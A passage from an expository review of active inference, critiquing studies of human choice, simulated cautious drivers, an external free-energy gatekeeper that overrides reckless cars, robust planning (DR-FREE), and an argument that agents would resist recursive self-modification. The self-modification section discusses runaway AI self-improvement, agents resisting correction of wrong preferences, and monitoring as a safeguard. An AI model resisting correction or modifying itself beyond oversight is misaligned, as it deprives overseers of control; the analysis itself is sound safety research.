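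Without the ranger's help, the risky path averages six apples, the same as the safe one, with a standard deviation of 4.9. This is close to a textbook test of economic risk aversion, and participants chose the two paths about equally often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they "did not show any aversion to variability", although elsewhere they describe participants who did not know the context as leaning towards the safe path. The lack of aversion is also weaker evidence than it looks, because participants received money for their total over 120 trials. Most of the luck averages out over that many trials, so even a cautious person had little reason to prefer the safe path on any one of them.

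Participants nearly always asked the ranger when they could. In the good context, they took the risky path almost every time. In the bad context, they tried it at first and then mostly switched to the safe path. They occasionally returned to the risky path late in the experiment, which the model did not capture. Their early choices of the risky path in the bad context look like curiosity about the odds.

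Asking the ranger is harder to interpret because a reward maximiser that knows the odds will ask too. By always asking, it can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one. This yields 7.8 apples on average, or 6.8 after paying the ranger, compared with 6 for never asking.

The fitted active inference model had five adjustable parameters. Three were weights on the parts of G, namely information about the odds, information about the context, and expected reward, and the other two were a learning rate and a prior. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two reinforcement learning models, one that only learned the value of each option and one that also learned a model of the task. Active inference scored best of the three on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a model for predicting the choices and penalises it for each adjustable parameter.

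Neither rival model included any reward for gaining information. A simulated agent whose information weights were zero almost never asked at first, because it expected six apples from either path and asking meant giving up one. The real participants, unlike that agent, had been told that the two contexts had different rewards. A reward maximiser with the same knowledge could have had reason to ask from the first trial. The comparison therefore shows that a model with information-seeking outperforms two models without it, but not that people weigh information as G prescribes, particularly as the three weights could take different values, whereas in G they are equal.

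### What the reviewers doubted

The first round of reviews, which the journal eLife published, was critical of the paper, then called *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*. One reviewer pointed out that it did not describe the rival model or how either model was fitted, and that its model comparison did not penalise complexity. The reviewer also doubted, given the size of the error bars, that active inference had outperformed the rival model, and considered the central claim "unvalidated".

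Zhang and colleagues responded by adding the model-based learner and the complexity penalty. They also generated artificial choices from each model and confirmed that the fitting procedure could identify which model had produced them. They conceded that someone could design a better reinforcement learning model with a similar exploration strategy. In a later round they added a trial-by-trial comparison of the model with people's choices. In their final assessment, the editors rated the evidence "solid", their term for work whose methods broadly support its claims with only minor weaknesses.

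The brain results drew more criticism in peer review. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and looked for places where estimated activity rose or fell with each part of G. When many brain regions and time points are tested, some will appear to match by luck. The first two versions of the paper did not correct for this, and Zhang and colleagues argued that chance was unlikely to produce such long-lasting correlations. The reviewer replied that this argument made no sense. After correction, some of the regions changed, and the researchers described the results as somewhat unstable.

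In the final version, activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, tracked expected free energy when people decided whether to ask. When they chose a path, the clearest match was in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, further back on the side of the frontal lobe. But activity in the same left-hemisphere region tracked expected reward alone almost as well. The average t-value, which measures how far a correlation stands out from noise, had a magnitude of 4.8 for expected free energy and 4.7 for reward. The signs were opposite because lower expected free energy is better. Another reviewer had asked how one could know that the brain was computing these quantities rather than simpler ones that rise and fall with them, and the recordings do not settle this.

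Zhang and colleagues changed their paper's title because of its vocabulary. They had used "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the odds, which sampling can reduce, and "risk" for uncertainty about the context. A reviewer familiar with the theory explained that the corresponding terms in their equation were both information gains. Active inference researchers call the first "novelty" and the second "salience", and reserve "risk" and "ambiguity" for the other way of splitting G. Zhang and colleagues then replaced "ambiguity" with "novelty" and "risk" with "variability".

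Without the change from "ambiguity" to "variability", a reader could have mistaken the brain response for a response to sensor noise, which the study did not examine. "Variability" still covers both uncertainty about the context and the variance that remains once the context is known. Zhang and colleagues define it as the variance inherent in the environment, but the ranger sells information about the context, and knowing the context reduces the standard deviation of the risky path only from 4.9 apples to 3.4.

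### Points for looking at something unpleasant

The experiments with snacks and apples gave people little to fear. Smith, Lavalley and colleagues (2023), in *Elevated decision uncertainty and reduced avoidance drives*, studied approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same choice can bring something good and something bad. Their 480 participants included people with depression or anxiety, people with substance use disorders, and a healthy comparison group.

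On each of 60 trials, a participant moved a figure to one of nine positions on a runway. The position set the probabilities of two outcomes, which ranged from 90% and 10% at one end to 10% and 90% at the other. In the conflict trials, one outcome was an unpleasant picture and sound with 2, 4 or 6 points, and the other was a pleasant picture and sound with no points. The points had no cash value.

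The fitted model had two parameters per person. The first, aversion, is how far the unpleasant outcome lies below the pleasant one in log-preference. Each point adds one nat, so an aversion of 3 means three points would just make up for the picture and sound. The second measures how random the person's choices are. On average, the position that the fitted model rated most probable matched the participant's actual choice in 75% of trials, compared with 11% for guessing among nine positions.

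| Group | People | Average aversion, in nats | Average randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97 | 3.53 | 3.96 |
| Depression or anxiety | 208 | 2.97 | 4.14 |
| Substance use disorder | 175 | 1.70 | 5.26 |

When two points are offered, a person with the healthy group's average aversion does better to avoid the unpleasant outcome, by 1.53 nats, while a person with the substance use group's average aversion does better to accept it, by 0.30 nats. The formula is the same for both, and only the fitted aversion differs.

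Smith and colleagues designed the study to replicate their own earlier work and preregistered it, fixing the analysis in advance. The lower aversion in substance use disorders replicated. In depression and anxiety, it appeared only among women. The earlier finding that people with depression or anxiety choose more randomly did not replicate, and the greater randomness in the substance use group disappeared after the researchers adjusted for reading scores, a rough measure of general ability.

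The group that included anxious patients was no more averse than the healthy group, but across all participants, those with higher fitted aversion reported more anxiety about the pictures. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports a similar result using a different kind of model. People who felt more anxious during that task gave up rewards to avoid unpleasant outcomes, and the researchers explained this with a reinforcement learning model in which some people are more sensitive to punishment, relative to reward, than others. Both models attribute caution to how bad the person finds the unpleasant outcome.

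Neuroscience News reported on research at the University of Minnesota Medical School in which anxious people explored more after failures, while apathetic people explored less. Worry and curiosity therefore do not seem to be opposites in people.

The runway task also shows that the distinctive parts of G may contribute little to a successful fit. In the theory's terms, the task has some ambiguity because the outcome is still random once the position is known. The ambiguity is 0.325 nats at either end of the runway and 0.693 in the middle. Smith and colleagues write that the task has none, since participants always know which trial they face and where the figure stands.

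The risk term alone and the full outcome form of G predict different choices. For a person with an aversion of 3.53 and an offer of four points, the unpleasant outcome is preferred by 0.47 nats. Under the risk term alone, this person would choose the position with a 60% chance of that outcome, because the term is smallest when the outcome probabilities match the preferences. Under the full form, they would choose the end of the runway, where the chance is 90%. Smith and colleagues give the full form, written as goals plus information. The position reveals nothing new, so only the expected log-preference remains. An ordinary utility model with the same rule for turning scores into choices would therefore predict the same behaviour, and the caution comes entirely from the aversion.

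### From fitted people to artificial agents

Model fitting can show which of several formulas best predicts a set of choices, but it compares only the formulas someone has tried, which is why the missing exploration bonus matters in the apple experiment. A good fit is also easier to get than it sounds. An eLife reviewer cited the complete class theorem from statistics, which Zhang and colleagues then added to their discussion. They take it to mean that any behaviour will look like ideal Bayesian decision-making under some choice of prior beliefs, whatever the rewards. The reviewer counted this as a strength because fitting then reveals which priors a person has. It also means that a Bayesian model can fit a reckless person as easily as a careful one.

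In the snack experiment, the preferences that the model inferred from students' choices correlated at 0.90 with the students' own ratings, which is good independent evidence that the fitted numbers are meaningful. But the numbers varied widely between people. One student's preferences for the six snacks spanned 0.44 nats and another's spanned 19.2. The fitted precisions ran from 2 to 8, the limits that the experimenters had set, and 7 of the 20 students were at one of those limits. On the runway, the standard deviation of the aversion across participants was 2.91 nats, larger than the average of 2.62. People therefore have no single degree of caution that a designer could copy by adopting the formula.

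The weights on information can be set just as freely. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that ignored reward as well as the one that ignored information. The agent that ignored reward paid the ranger on nearly every trial and explored the risky path as readily in the bad context as in the good one, until it had little left to learn there. Both agents used the same formula as the models fitted to the participants.

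Resemblance to people is also a poor guide to safety. A model of a driver can match how people brake and still brake too late. An agent that minimised the outcome form of G would accept a 20% chance of the unpleasant outcome to gain one bit of information if it had the average healthy participant's aversion, and a 41% chance if it had the average aversion of the substance use group. Those risks may be reasonable when the unpleasant outcome is an ugly picture. Aversion to an injury would have to be far higher, and nobody can infer the right level from choices about snacks, apples and pictures.

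## Safety applications: cautious driving, a gatekeeper for cars, and a brake on self-modification

Drivers constantly trade progress against harm, so driving is a harder test of the claim than choosing between snacks. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and at several universities have built simulated drivers that minimise expected free energy (G). Another group has used free energy to supervise simulated cars that drive by ordinary rules. One researcher has argued that G would discourage an AI system from rewriting itself too quickly.

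### Slowing for a pedestrian who may not be there

Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, simulated a car approaching a large obstacle, such as a stopped bus, that may hide a pedestrian who will step into the road. The driver cannot tell whether anyone is there until the car reaches a point where the driver can see behind the obstacle.

The hidden state includes whether the pedestrian exists, where they are, how the car is moving, and whether there is a conflict, meaning that the car has come within two metres of the pedestrian or left its lane. The model represents its beliefs as a large set of *particles*, each a complete guess about the situation, so a 20% belief in a pedestrian means that about a fifth of the weight lies on guesses that include one. Every 0.2 seconds, the model samples many four-second sequences of accelerations, scores each by the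 outcome form of G (goals plus information), samples again around the best ones, and executes the first action of a top-scoring sequence.

The researchers set the driver's preferences by hand to favour travelling at the speed limit of 10 metres per second, staying near the middle of the lane, accelerating and braking gently, and never having a conflict. They ran four simulations, each with a 20% true chance of a pedestrian.

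| Driver's belief in a pedestrian | Can the car move sideways? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Slowed, then sped up once the driver could see |
| 0% | No | Kept close to the speed limit |
| 20% | Yes | Slowed less, moved left and saw behind the obstacle about a second sooner |
| 0% | Yes | Drove straight on at speed |

The driver slowed down entirely because of its preferences. Engström and colleagues say so about the first simulation, where the driver could see more only by moving forward, which it already preferred to do. A planner with the same beliefs that maximised expected log-preference and ignored information would also have slowed down.

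The driver moved left because the information term rewarded leaving the middle of the lane for a better view, which let the car speed up sooner. Here curiosity made the driver both safer and faster. But the term rewards learning whether something is there, and it would reward a look behind the bus just as much if the driver thought there was a 20% chance of a litter bin there.

This reward is puzzlingly large. Engström and colleagues report that positions with a view scored about 75 units higher on information than positions without one. A 20% belief contains only 0.50 nats of uncertainty, and even counting that at each of the plan's 20 steps would give 10 nats. Most of the 75 units must come from somewhere else, probably from the model's entropy estimate, which smooths over sampled positions that include a faraway placeholder for "no pedestrian seen". The researchers present the use of one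 scale for goals and information as a strength of active inference. In this model, the relative weight of the two seems to have depended on an estimation method that some of the researchers later replaced because it was inaccurate.

The simulations with a 0% belief that a pedestrian is present show how much caution depends on what the driver believes. A driver who is wrongly sure that nobody is there has no reason to slow down and no uncertainty to resolve by moving left. Engström and colleagues compare this driver to novice and drunk drivers. They placed no pedestrian behind the obstacle in any run, so the simulations don't measure how often the car would hit someone.

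### Looking up from the phone

In a second scenario, the driver wants to text while driving on an empty road. When the driver looks away, small random disturbances to the steering make the car's position in the lane increasingly uncertain. The preference for looking at the road has a log-probability of −7, so the driver would like to look at the road in only about one step in 1,100.

Here the information term makes the driver look back at the road. Preferences favor the phone by about 7 nats at every level of uncertainty, so on preferences alone the driver would never look up. As the driver becomes less sure of the car's position, a glance at the road becomes more informative, and eventually the expected information gain exceeds this difference. With a stronger preference for the phone (−10), the driver waits until the uncertainty is greater.

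The model needs this bonus partly because it scores fixed plans. A conditional planner would look up in order to stay in its lane, even if it placed no value on information for its own sake. The information term substitutes for that kind of planning, but it doesn't account for how useful the information is.

Engström and colleagues compared the results with published findings on distracted drivers. Like people, the texting model drove more slowly, wandered more in its lane and made more large steering corrections. On a lane 2.5 metres wide instead of 3, it slowed down further and took shorter and more frequent glances at the phone, as people do in other studies. The model matched people only in the direction of these effects. The researchers ran it ten times for 30 seconds in each condition and did not fit it to any driver's data. The model's glances at the road last a fifth of a second,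 which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Human drivers as the standard

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, put a later model through a stricter comparison. It covered three emergencies: a car ahead that brakes hard, an oncoming car that swerves across the road, and a car that turns right into the driver's path without giving way. The researchers tuned the model by hand on the first two and then ran it unchanged on the third, for which a Canadian simulator study had recorded how people reacted. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

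The researchers then removed one mechanism at a time. Without the information term, the model behaved almost exactly as before, except for its reaction times behind a braking car. This is unsurprising, since a driver about to crash can do little to learn what the other car will do next. The researchers suggest that G could perhaps be reduced to its goal-seeking part in these emergencies, which would make the model resemble an established engineering method that plans over beliefs. However, the information term had a substantial effect in additional simulations with restricted visibility.

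That leaves a set of preferences with very large penalties. A collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second has a log-preference of −10,000, and leaving the road has −15,000. Under the first penalty, an agent would accept at most a 1 in 14,400 chance of a crash in exchange for one bit of information, a far stricter limit than that of the T-maze agents. But the preference for gentle driving is also sharp, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. Each 0.2-second step of braking at 5 metres per second squared therefore incurs a penalty of 1,250 nats, an eighth of the crash penalty. Schumann and colleagues tuned these numbers until the model behaved like people, and a designer who wanted a safer driver would choose different ones.

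Beliefs about other drivers mattered as much as the penalties did. The first version of the prediction step included every movement that another car could physically make, so the model expected cars in the next lane to veer into its own and was unrealistically cautious even when nothing was wrong. Schumann and colleagues then made the model assume that others obey traffic rules until they visibly break them. This made its behavior more human but less safe in one emergency, when another car turned into its path without stopping. The full model often crashed, as people did, while a version without the assumption avoided nearly every crash.

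The same thing happened with the oncoming car. When it swerved at a medium angle, most people in a British simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6%. The researchers wanted to reproduce human errors, so a high crash rate counts as a success, and a close match to human drivers is not evidence of caution.

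Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, started from the hidden-pedestrian model but aimed for safety instead of realism. In simulation, their car collided less often than cars that only reacted, followed fixed rules or used reinforcement learning. They added two mechanisms to the standard agent, both of which act on its beliefs.

The first change stops the agent from forgetting a hidden pedestrian. A particle may place the pedestrian in view by now, and when nobody appears, the ordinary update discards it, even though the person could still be standing behind the obstacle. The new rule moves such a particle back to its starting position for as long as that spot is hidden from the car. The second change makes the pedestrians in a small fraction of the particles suddenly rush forward, turn back or freeze during planning.

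The planner averages over all the particles, so if 5% of them contain a pedestrian who rushes out, a crash with that pedestrian counts at 5% of its penalty. Chen and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case, but it is better described as deliberate pessimism about the odds, and it works only if the crash penalty is large enough for a small fraction of it to matter. Nothing in G required either addition, and the researchers evidently did not think that minimising G alone was cautious enough.

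### A gatekeeper for reckless cars

Free energy can also measure how dangerous an agent's actions are, even if the agent does not minimise it. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, propose a *gatekeeper*, a separate program that simulates what an agent is about to do, scores the result against the preferences of the people affected, and intervenes if the score is too bad. The agent cannot see those preferences, which makes it harder for it to exploit loopholes in them.

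They tested the idea on a simulated highway with 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic and changed lanes aggressively. The other twelve were test cars, which followed fixed rules for either a "Hotshot" style, tailgating and forcing their way into gaps, or a "Defensive" style. In one condition, four of the test cars had gatekeepers and the other eight drove as Hotshots throughout. In another, all twelve had gatekeepers. In two comparison conditions, the test cars were either all Hotshots or all Defensive drivers. Each condition had 1,200 runs of up to 80 steps, and a run ended early if a tracked test car crashed or if six or more cars were in a collision.

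Every five steps, a gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long. At each step it calculated a loss based on how far the car was from its target speed, whether it had crashed, how close it was to its neighbours, and how fast it was approaching them. It added up the average losses, giving later steps less weight, and then averaged the total with those of nearby cars. The car switched to Defensive when the result rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. Using two thresholds kept the cars from switching back and forth.

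With all twelve gatekeepers, the test cars crashed about as rarely as Defensive drivers for the first half of the run and more often after that. For much of this time they drove nearly as fast as Hotshots, and around step 25 their loss was clearly lower than either comparison group's. Usually, between 10% and 40% of the test cars were in Defensive mode. With four gatekeepers, the cars crashed only slightly less often than with none. All-Defensive driving still prevented the most crashes, but using all twelve gatekeepers provided most of the same safety with less loss of speed.

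The experiment provides little evidence about free energy, however, because the researchers removed every entropy term from the measure before they tested it. They turn losses into preferences by making the probability of an outcome proportional to exp(−β × loss), where β sets how strongly people care. The log-preference is then the loss times −β, plus a constant. Without the entropy terms, the measure reduces to expected loss with a discount for later steps. Walters and colleagues state that this is identical to discounted expected utility, so an engineer could have built the same gatekeeper without active inference.

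They justify removing the terms by saying that the gatekeepers could observe everything. But seeing every car exactly does not make the future certain, and simulating 128 futures is useful only because they can differ. For an agent that sees the state exactly, information gain equals the entropy of its forecast, as it did for the clearly seen coin. If the terms had stayed in, expected free energy would have given a lower danger score to a stretch of road where many different things might happen.

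If people rate the worst possible loss as a thousand times less desirable than the best, the whole range between them spans 6.9 nats, and ten bits of information would be enough to outweigh it. Walters and colleagues, who want to use this family of measures for safety, seem aware of the problem. Where exploration is unwelcome, as in safety-critical applications, they advise against the standard expected free energy and recommend the free energy of the future, which penalizes information gain instead of rewarding it. They would keep expected free energy for areas such as research, corporate strategy and entertainment.

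Whether the recommended measure penalises unpredictability depends on how it is derived. Walters and colleagues combine preferences over observations with the agent's own beliefs about states when they derive expected free energy, but not when they derive the free energy of the future. If they had done so in both derivations, the penalty would have cancelled out. An engineer who wants the penalty therefore has to check which version the software implements.

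The gatekeeper also has weaknesses. If something goes wrong in one future out of a thousand, a batch of 128 simulations will miss it 88% of the time. Averaging over neighbours can also hide a danger. If a car scores 5 and its three neighbours each score 1, the average is 2, which is too low to trigger the Defensive mode. The averaging is meant to make cars account for each other, but it may also slow down a calm car that is close to a dangerous one. The test was also unusually easy, because the gatekeepers simulated the road using the simulator's own probabilities instead of a model learned from data.

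The gatekeeper is a sensible design, and more gatekeepers made the simulated road safer. But engineers add it from outside, with its own preferences and threshold, whereas the original claim was that minimising G would make such additions unnecessary.

### An agent that cannot foresee its successor

A more ambitious argument concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself and each improved version does the same. Some researchers fear that this could cause an explosion of capability that nobody can control. Buteau, in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, argues that an active inference agent would hold back because its objective penalizes large changes to itself.

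In this argument, a change to the agent's own model is one more action, which the agent scores by G. To score it, the agent has to predict what it will observe once it has become its successor. An exact prediction would require running the successor in full, which takes too much computation, so the agent makes a rough estimate from its present model. The estimate gets worse as the change gets bigger. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for not knowing what it would become, and this penalty grows faster than the size of the change.

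Buteau measures the size of a change by the *Fisher-Rao distance*. For two probability distributions, this is twice the angle whose cosine is the sum, over all outcomes, of the square root of the product of the two probabilities. If an agent's sensor model goes from 90% accurate to 80% accurate, the distance is 0.284. The theorem states that, for small changes, the penalty for changing the agent's sensor model is at least C × d², where d is the distance and C is a positive constant. The bound is quadratic because half the square of the distance approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which in this example gives 0.040 nats against an exact value of 0.037. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the minimum penalty.

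The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The agent scores changes to itself by G, as it does all other actions, including the decision about how much effort to spend on predicting its successor.
- The agent needs its computing power for its own thinking, so it cannot afford to simulate a successor exactly.
- Any change to the agent's model changes its behaviour by at least a proportionate amount.
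- The agent can learn its model's parameters from data, and it will visit the states where the change would make a difference.

The quadratic bound covers only changes to the sensor model. Modifying the agent's preferences, starting beliefs or model of how the world changes adds no ambiguity. Buteau argues that the risk term penalises these modifications because they alter the agent's behaviour, which moves its outcomes away from its current preferences. This second bound, on risk, holds only if the agent already expects to get roughly what it wants.

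Buteau also works out what happens over many generations. The original agent must predict the whole chain of successors from its own starting point, so the error grows with each step. If ten equal changes go in the same direction, the bound adds up to 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385 times its value for one step. The total is much smaller for an agent that keeps reversing its changes, but that agent also changes little overall.

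### A cost that the formula counts as a reward

Buteau's main term is the mutual information between the agent's future observations and its successor's parameters, in other words how much those observations would tell the agent about what it has become. The derivation obtains this by splitting the entropy of the predicted observation in a known environment s:

H[P(o | s)] = E[H[P(o | s, m)]] + I(o; m | s)

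Here m is the successor's model and I is the mutual information. The first part is sensor noise that would remain even if the agent knew its successor exactly. Buteau calls the whole sum ambiguity, so the second part penalizes an agent that is unsure about m.

But Buteau makes the model's parameters part of the hidden state at the start of the argument, so ambiguity covers only the first part, the noise that remains once m is known. The second part is novelty, which the outcome form of G subtracts. So the term that is supposed to deter the agent favours the change in the standard formula.

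Even with Buteau's definition of ambiguity, the mutual information is not a net penalty in the outcome form. When the environment is known, the entropies in the risk and ambiguity terms cancel, leaving only the expected log-preference.

A small example shows the difference. An agent knows the state of its environment, and its sensor is right 90% of the time. The agent prefers readings to be correct 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the sensor matches its preferences exactly. It considers two changes to its sensor model and is unsure which of two successors each would produce. The table gives each change's effect on the agent's score one step ahead, in nats. Positive numbers count against the change.

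| Possible accuracy of the successor, at even odds | Mutual information | Change in G, Buteau's ambiguity | Change in G, parameters as hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 80% | 0.075 | 0 | −0.075 |
| 90% or 50% | 0.102 | 0.439 | 0.338 |

In the first row, the average accuracy stays at 90%. By Buteau's count the agent is indifferent to the change, and by the standard count it favors the change because it would learn how it turns out. Buteau's bound on the total cost excludes this case, because it requires the successor's sensors to be at least as noisy on average as the current ones. The second row meets that requirement. There the change is unattractive only because the agent expects worse readings, and the mutual information makes it less unattractive.

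The state form does not support the argument. Buteau gives the agent no preference for one model over another, so in this form the agent's uncertainty about the successor earns a bonus equal to the full entropy of its beliefs about m. Buteau notes that imagined outcomes teach an agent less than observed ones, but the agent's observations here would come from the real world after the change.

The free energy of the future, in the form with preferences over states, would penalise uncertainty about a successor. An agent that minimised this quantity might well avoid large changes to itself, but it would also avoid learning most other things.

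Another difficulty is the assumption that the agent cannot predict its successor. Simulating all of a successor's planning may take a lot of computation, but the mutual information depends only on the successor's sensor model, which in these small agents is a table of probabilities. An agent that decides to replace one table with another knows what the new table contains. Because it has no uncertainty about those numbers, the mutual information is zero, however much they differ from the old ones. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that retrains itself on new data and cannot tell in advance what it will learn.

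### How strong the brake was in the tests

Buteau tested the bounds on randomly generated agents with 3 to 12 hidden states and 28 to 1,738 adjustable parameters. The cost of a change in the sensor model rose with the distance to the power 2.01 to 2.08, whichever path the change took. When changes accumulated over ten steps, the total cost grew with the number of steps to the power 2.6 for a straight line and 1.75 for random wandering.

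The quadratic result was almost guaranteed. Buteau measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new sensor models, which for small changes is half the squared distance for any model of this kind. The result confirms that the software is correct, but it doesn't test the debatable step from a large change to a large uncertainty about the successor. When Buteau estimated the mutual information itself, it rose with about the 4.5th power of the distance, which Buteau reads as growing faster than the bound requires. But halving the distance then divides the mutual information by about 23 and the quadratic bound by only 4. If that trend continued, the mutual information would fall below the bound for small changes, which are the ones the theorem covers.

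The penalties through the risk term were small. A "radical" change to an agent's preferences, with a distance of 0.6, raised its foreseen risk by 0.0068 nats on average. An agent that chose in proportion to exp(−G) would reject such a change 50.2% of the time instead of 50%. Buteau's agents weight G 16 times more heavily and would reject it 52.7% of the time. Buteau correctly emphasises that preference changes carry the largest risk penalty of any component, but a penalty this small has little effect on whether an agent accepts them.

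Changes that make an agent more capable incurred even smaller penalties. In one experiment, Buteau altered agents step by step to increase their empowerment, the influence of their actions on what they observe. Most of the alteration went into their models of how the world moves, where ambiguity does not apply. The ambiguity penalty was at most about 10⁻⁷ nats and the risk penalty about 10⁻⁴. A runaway improvement in capability would presumably involve changes of this sort.

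The resistance also weakens when an agent expects to fail. Buteau calls such an agent "desperate" and simulated it by drawing its preferences at random, regardless of what it could achieve. Modifying itself could reduce this agent's risk by 0.21 to 0.38 nats, while an agent that already expected good outcomes could gain almost nothing. Buteau reports that the resistance weakens by a factor of 100 to 400, but the available risk reductions in the paper's own table give a factor of about 30 to 130, depending on the size of the agent.

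Buteau considers the weakening desirable because an aligned agent becomes desperate only when the people it serves are also in trouble, and they would want it to take risks. But an agent can also expect to fail because its operators have restricted it or because its model of the world is wrong. Buteau acknowledges that the model could be wrong and says the dangerous case is an agent that is both desperate and already misaligned. As a safeguard, Buteau proposes monitoring, since an agent's expected free energy should rise noticeably before it acts.

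Buteau acknowledges other limits. The results do not apply to current deep learning systems, which do not choose changes to themselves by minimising G, or to changes that outsiders make to an agent. The tests calculate the penalty for a change, but no agent in them had to choose whether to change, so nobody has shown that the penalty deters one. Buteau suggests offering an agent successors at different distances and checking whether it avoids the farther ones.

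The resistance also applies to beneficial changes. An agent that starts with the wrong preferences would resist correction as much as a well-designed agent would resist corruption, so Buteau concludes that the correction has to come from outside the agent's objective. An agent with a poor model of its surroundings has a similar problem. In the tests, such an agent expected some changes that made its model more accurate to leave it worse off, although they would have lowered its actual risk.

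## When the agent's model is wrong: methods that add robustness and constraints

An active inference agent uses its own model to calculate every term of expected free energy (G), including expected information gain. An agent can therefore be careful according to that model and still cause harm, like the simulated driver who was wrongly sure that nobody stood behind the bus.

### A polished ramp

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by a ramp or a lift. Its preferences assign probability 0.9 to arriving on time, one in a million to falling over, and the rest to arriving late. According to its model, the ramp gets it there on time apart from a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, and the lift always makes it late. The robot can see exactly how each trip ends, so both routes have zero ambiguity. The ramp has a risk of 0.105 nats and the lift 2.303, so the robot takes the ramp at least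 nine times in ten.

But a cleaner has polished the ramp, and the robot now falls on three trips in ten. With an accurate model, the ramp's risk would be 3.61 nats and the lift would be the better choice. The robot cannot detect the change from G, because it computes every term from the false forecast. If it is as confident in its estimated fall rate as it would be after a million trips, the novelty of one more trip is less than a millionth of a nat, so curiosity gives it almost no reason to test the floor first.

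The robot discovers the error by falling. The fall has a surprise of 13.8 nats, a strong signal that comes too late. The robot then raises its estimate only from one fall per million trips to two per million, and it takes the ramp again.

A reward maximiser with the same false model would make the same mistake, so this weakness is not specific to active inference. But it still matters for the claim that an agent minimising G needs no added safety rules.

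### Planning for the worst nearby world

Shafiei, Jesawada, Friston and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (*Nature Communications*), propose DR-FREE, a method for agents whose models may be wrong. DR-FREE starts from a model the agent has learned in training and considers every environment whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from that model is no more than a set radius. For each action, the agent computes the highest free energy that any of these environments could produce. It then chooses the policy that minimizes this worst case.

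Free energy here is an expected cost plus the divergence of the expected behavior of the agent and its surroundings from a reference distribution, which can encode the goal. It reduces to expected free energy when the radius is zero and the cost measures how unpredictable observations are.

The table applies the idea to the ramp. It gives the highest fall rate that each radius allows and the resulting risk, in nats.

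| Radius | Highest fall rate allowed | Worst-case risk of the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.10 |
| 2.5 | 21.9% | 2.58 |
| 3.53 | 30% | 3.61 |

If the robot is sure about the lift, whose risk stays at 2.30, it switches to the lift once the radius exceeds about 2.2 nats. This can happen while the true fall rate of 30% is still outside the set. But no radius helps if the model gives a fall zero probability. The divergence between that model and any environment with falls is infinite, so the set never includes one.

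The agent doesn't have to search every possible environment, because it needs to know only how bad the worst one is. Shafiei and colleagues prove that this environment lies on the edge of the set, where its divergence from the trained model equals the radius. That part of the free energy is then a known number, and the agent can find the rest by minimising a convex function of a single variable. This gives each action a "cost of ambiguity". The agent multiplies the action's prior probability by exp(−action cost − cost of ambiguity), so it tends to avoid actions whose consequences its model might predict wrongly.

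"Ambiguity" here means uncertainty about the model, which is close to the economists' unknown odds. Shafiei and colleagues point out that the ambiguity term in G instead measures the noise in observations under a given model. The two kinds of ambiguity also affect curiosity differently. Novelty gives an agent a bonus for trying something its model describes poorly, whereas DR-FREE penalises the agent for doing so. Shafiei and colleagues prove that an agent facing uncertainty about its model always ends up with a higher free energy than an agent without it.

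### Rovers with a spoiled model

Shafiei and colleagues tested DR-FREE on small wheeled rovers that had to reach a target in a 3 by 2 metre arena without hitting obstacles. They deliberately biased the training data by adding a tenth of the rover's previous position to each new reading, so a rover one metre from the centre appeared about ten centimetres further out than it was. They trained the model in three stages and compared DR-FREE with a free-energy agent that used the same model but had no protection against model errors.

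DR-FREE reached the target from every starting position at every stage. The unprotected agent hit an obstacle unless the straight path to the target was clear, and letting it plan up to 50 steps ahead did not help. Most of these runs were simulated, but a real rover using DR-FREE also reached the target.

The unprotected agent was a weak baseline, however. Its goal had a standard deviation of one centimetre, so being a metre from the target added about 5,000 nats to its score, while the penalty around each obstacle point peaked at about 127. Shafiei and colleagues explain that the goal term dominated the obstacle term, so the rover went straight ahead. The inaccurate model also contributed, since an agent with an accurate model reached the target even with a radius of zero.

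Maximum diffusion, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for taking varied paths, was also tested with the spoiled model. It succeeded in 25% to about 40% of runs when it planned only a short way ahead, but in all 12 runs with its best settings. So an agent could sometimes cope with this model error without planning for a worst case. DR-FREE did not need to plan far ahead, but it took 0.22 seconds to choose each action on the real platform, compared with 0.04 seconds for the unprotected agent.

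The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "Ant", which had to walk forward for 1,000 steps. A run ended early if the robot's body got too low or too high. None of DR-FREE's 30 runs ended early, compared with 6% of runs for the unprotected agent and 20% for maximum diffusion. DR-FREE also had the highest average score. However, the safety difference between DR-FREE and the unprotected agent is about two runs, and an agent that failed one time in fifteen would have a 13% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure.

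### More protection can mean more crashes

Too large a radius can make the agent less safe. When Shafiei and colleagues increased the radius by 50%, a rover drove straight into an obstacle beside it. As the radius grows, the worst-case cost eventually stops depending on it, and the agent picks whichever action has the smallest radius, whatever else that action does. Shafiei and colleagues had made the radius smaller near the target, reasoning that the agent could be more confident there, so the rover headed for the target and ignored the obstacles. They conclude that an agent that avoids model error does not necessarily avoid obstacles.

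The rovers still reached the target with a radius 90% smaller, although the true environment was then sometimes outside the set. They began to fail when the radius was zero.

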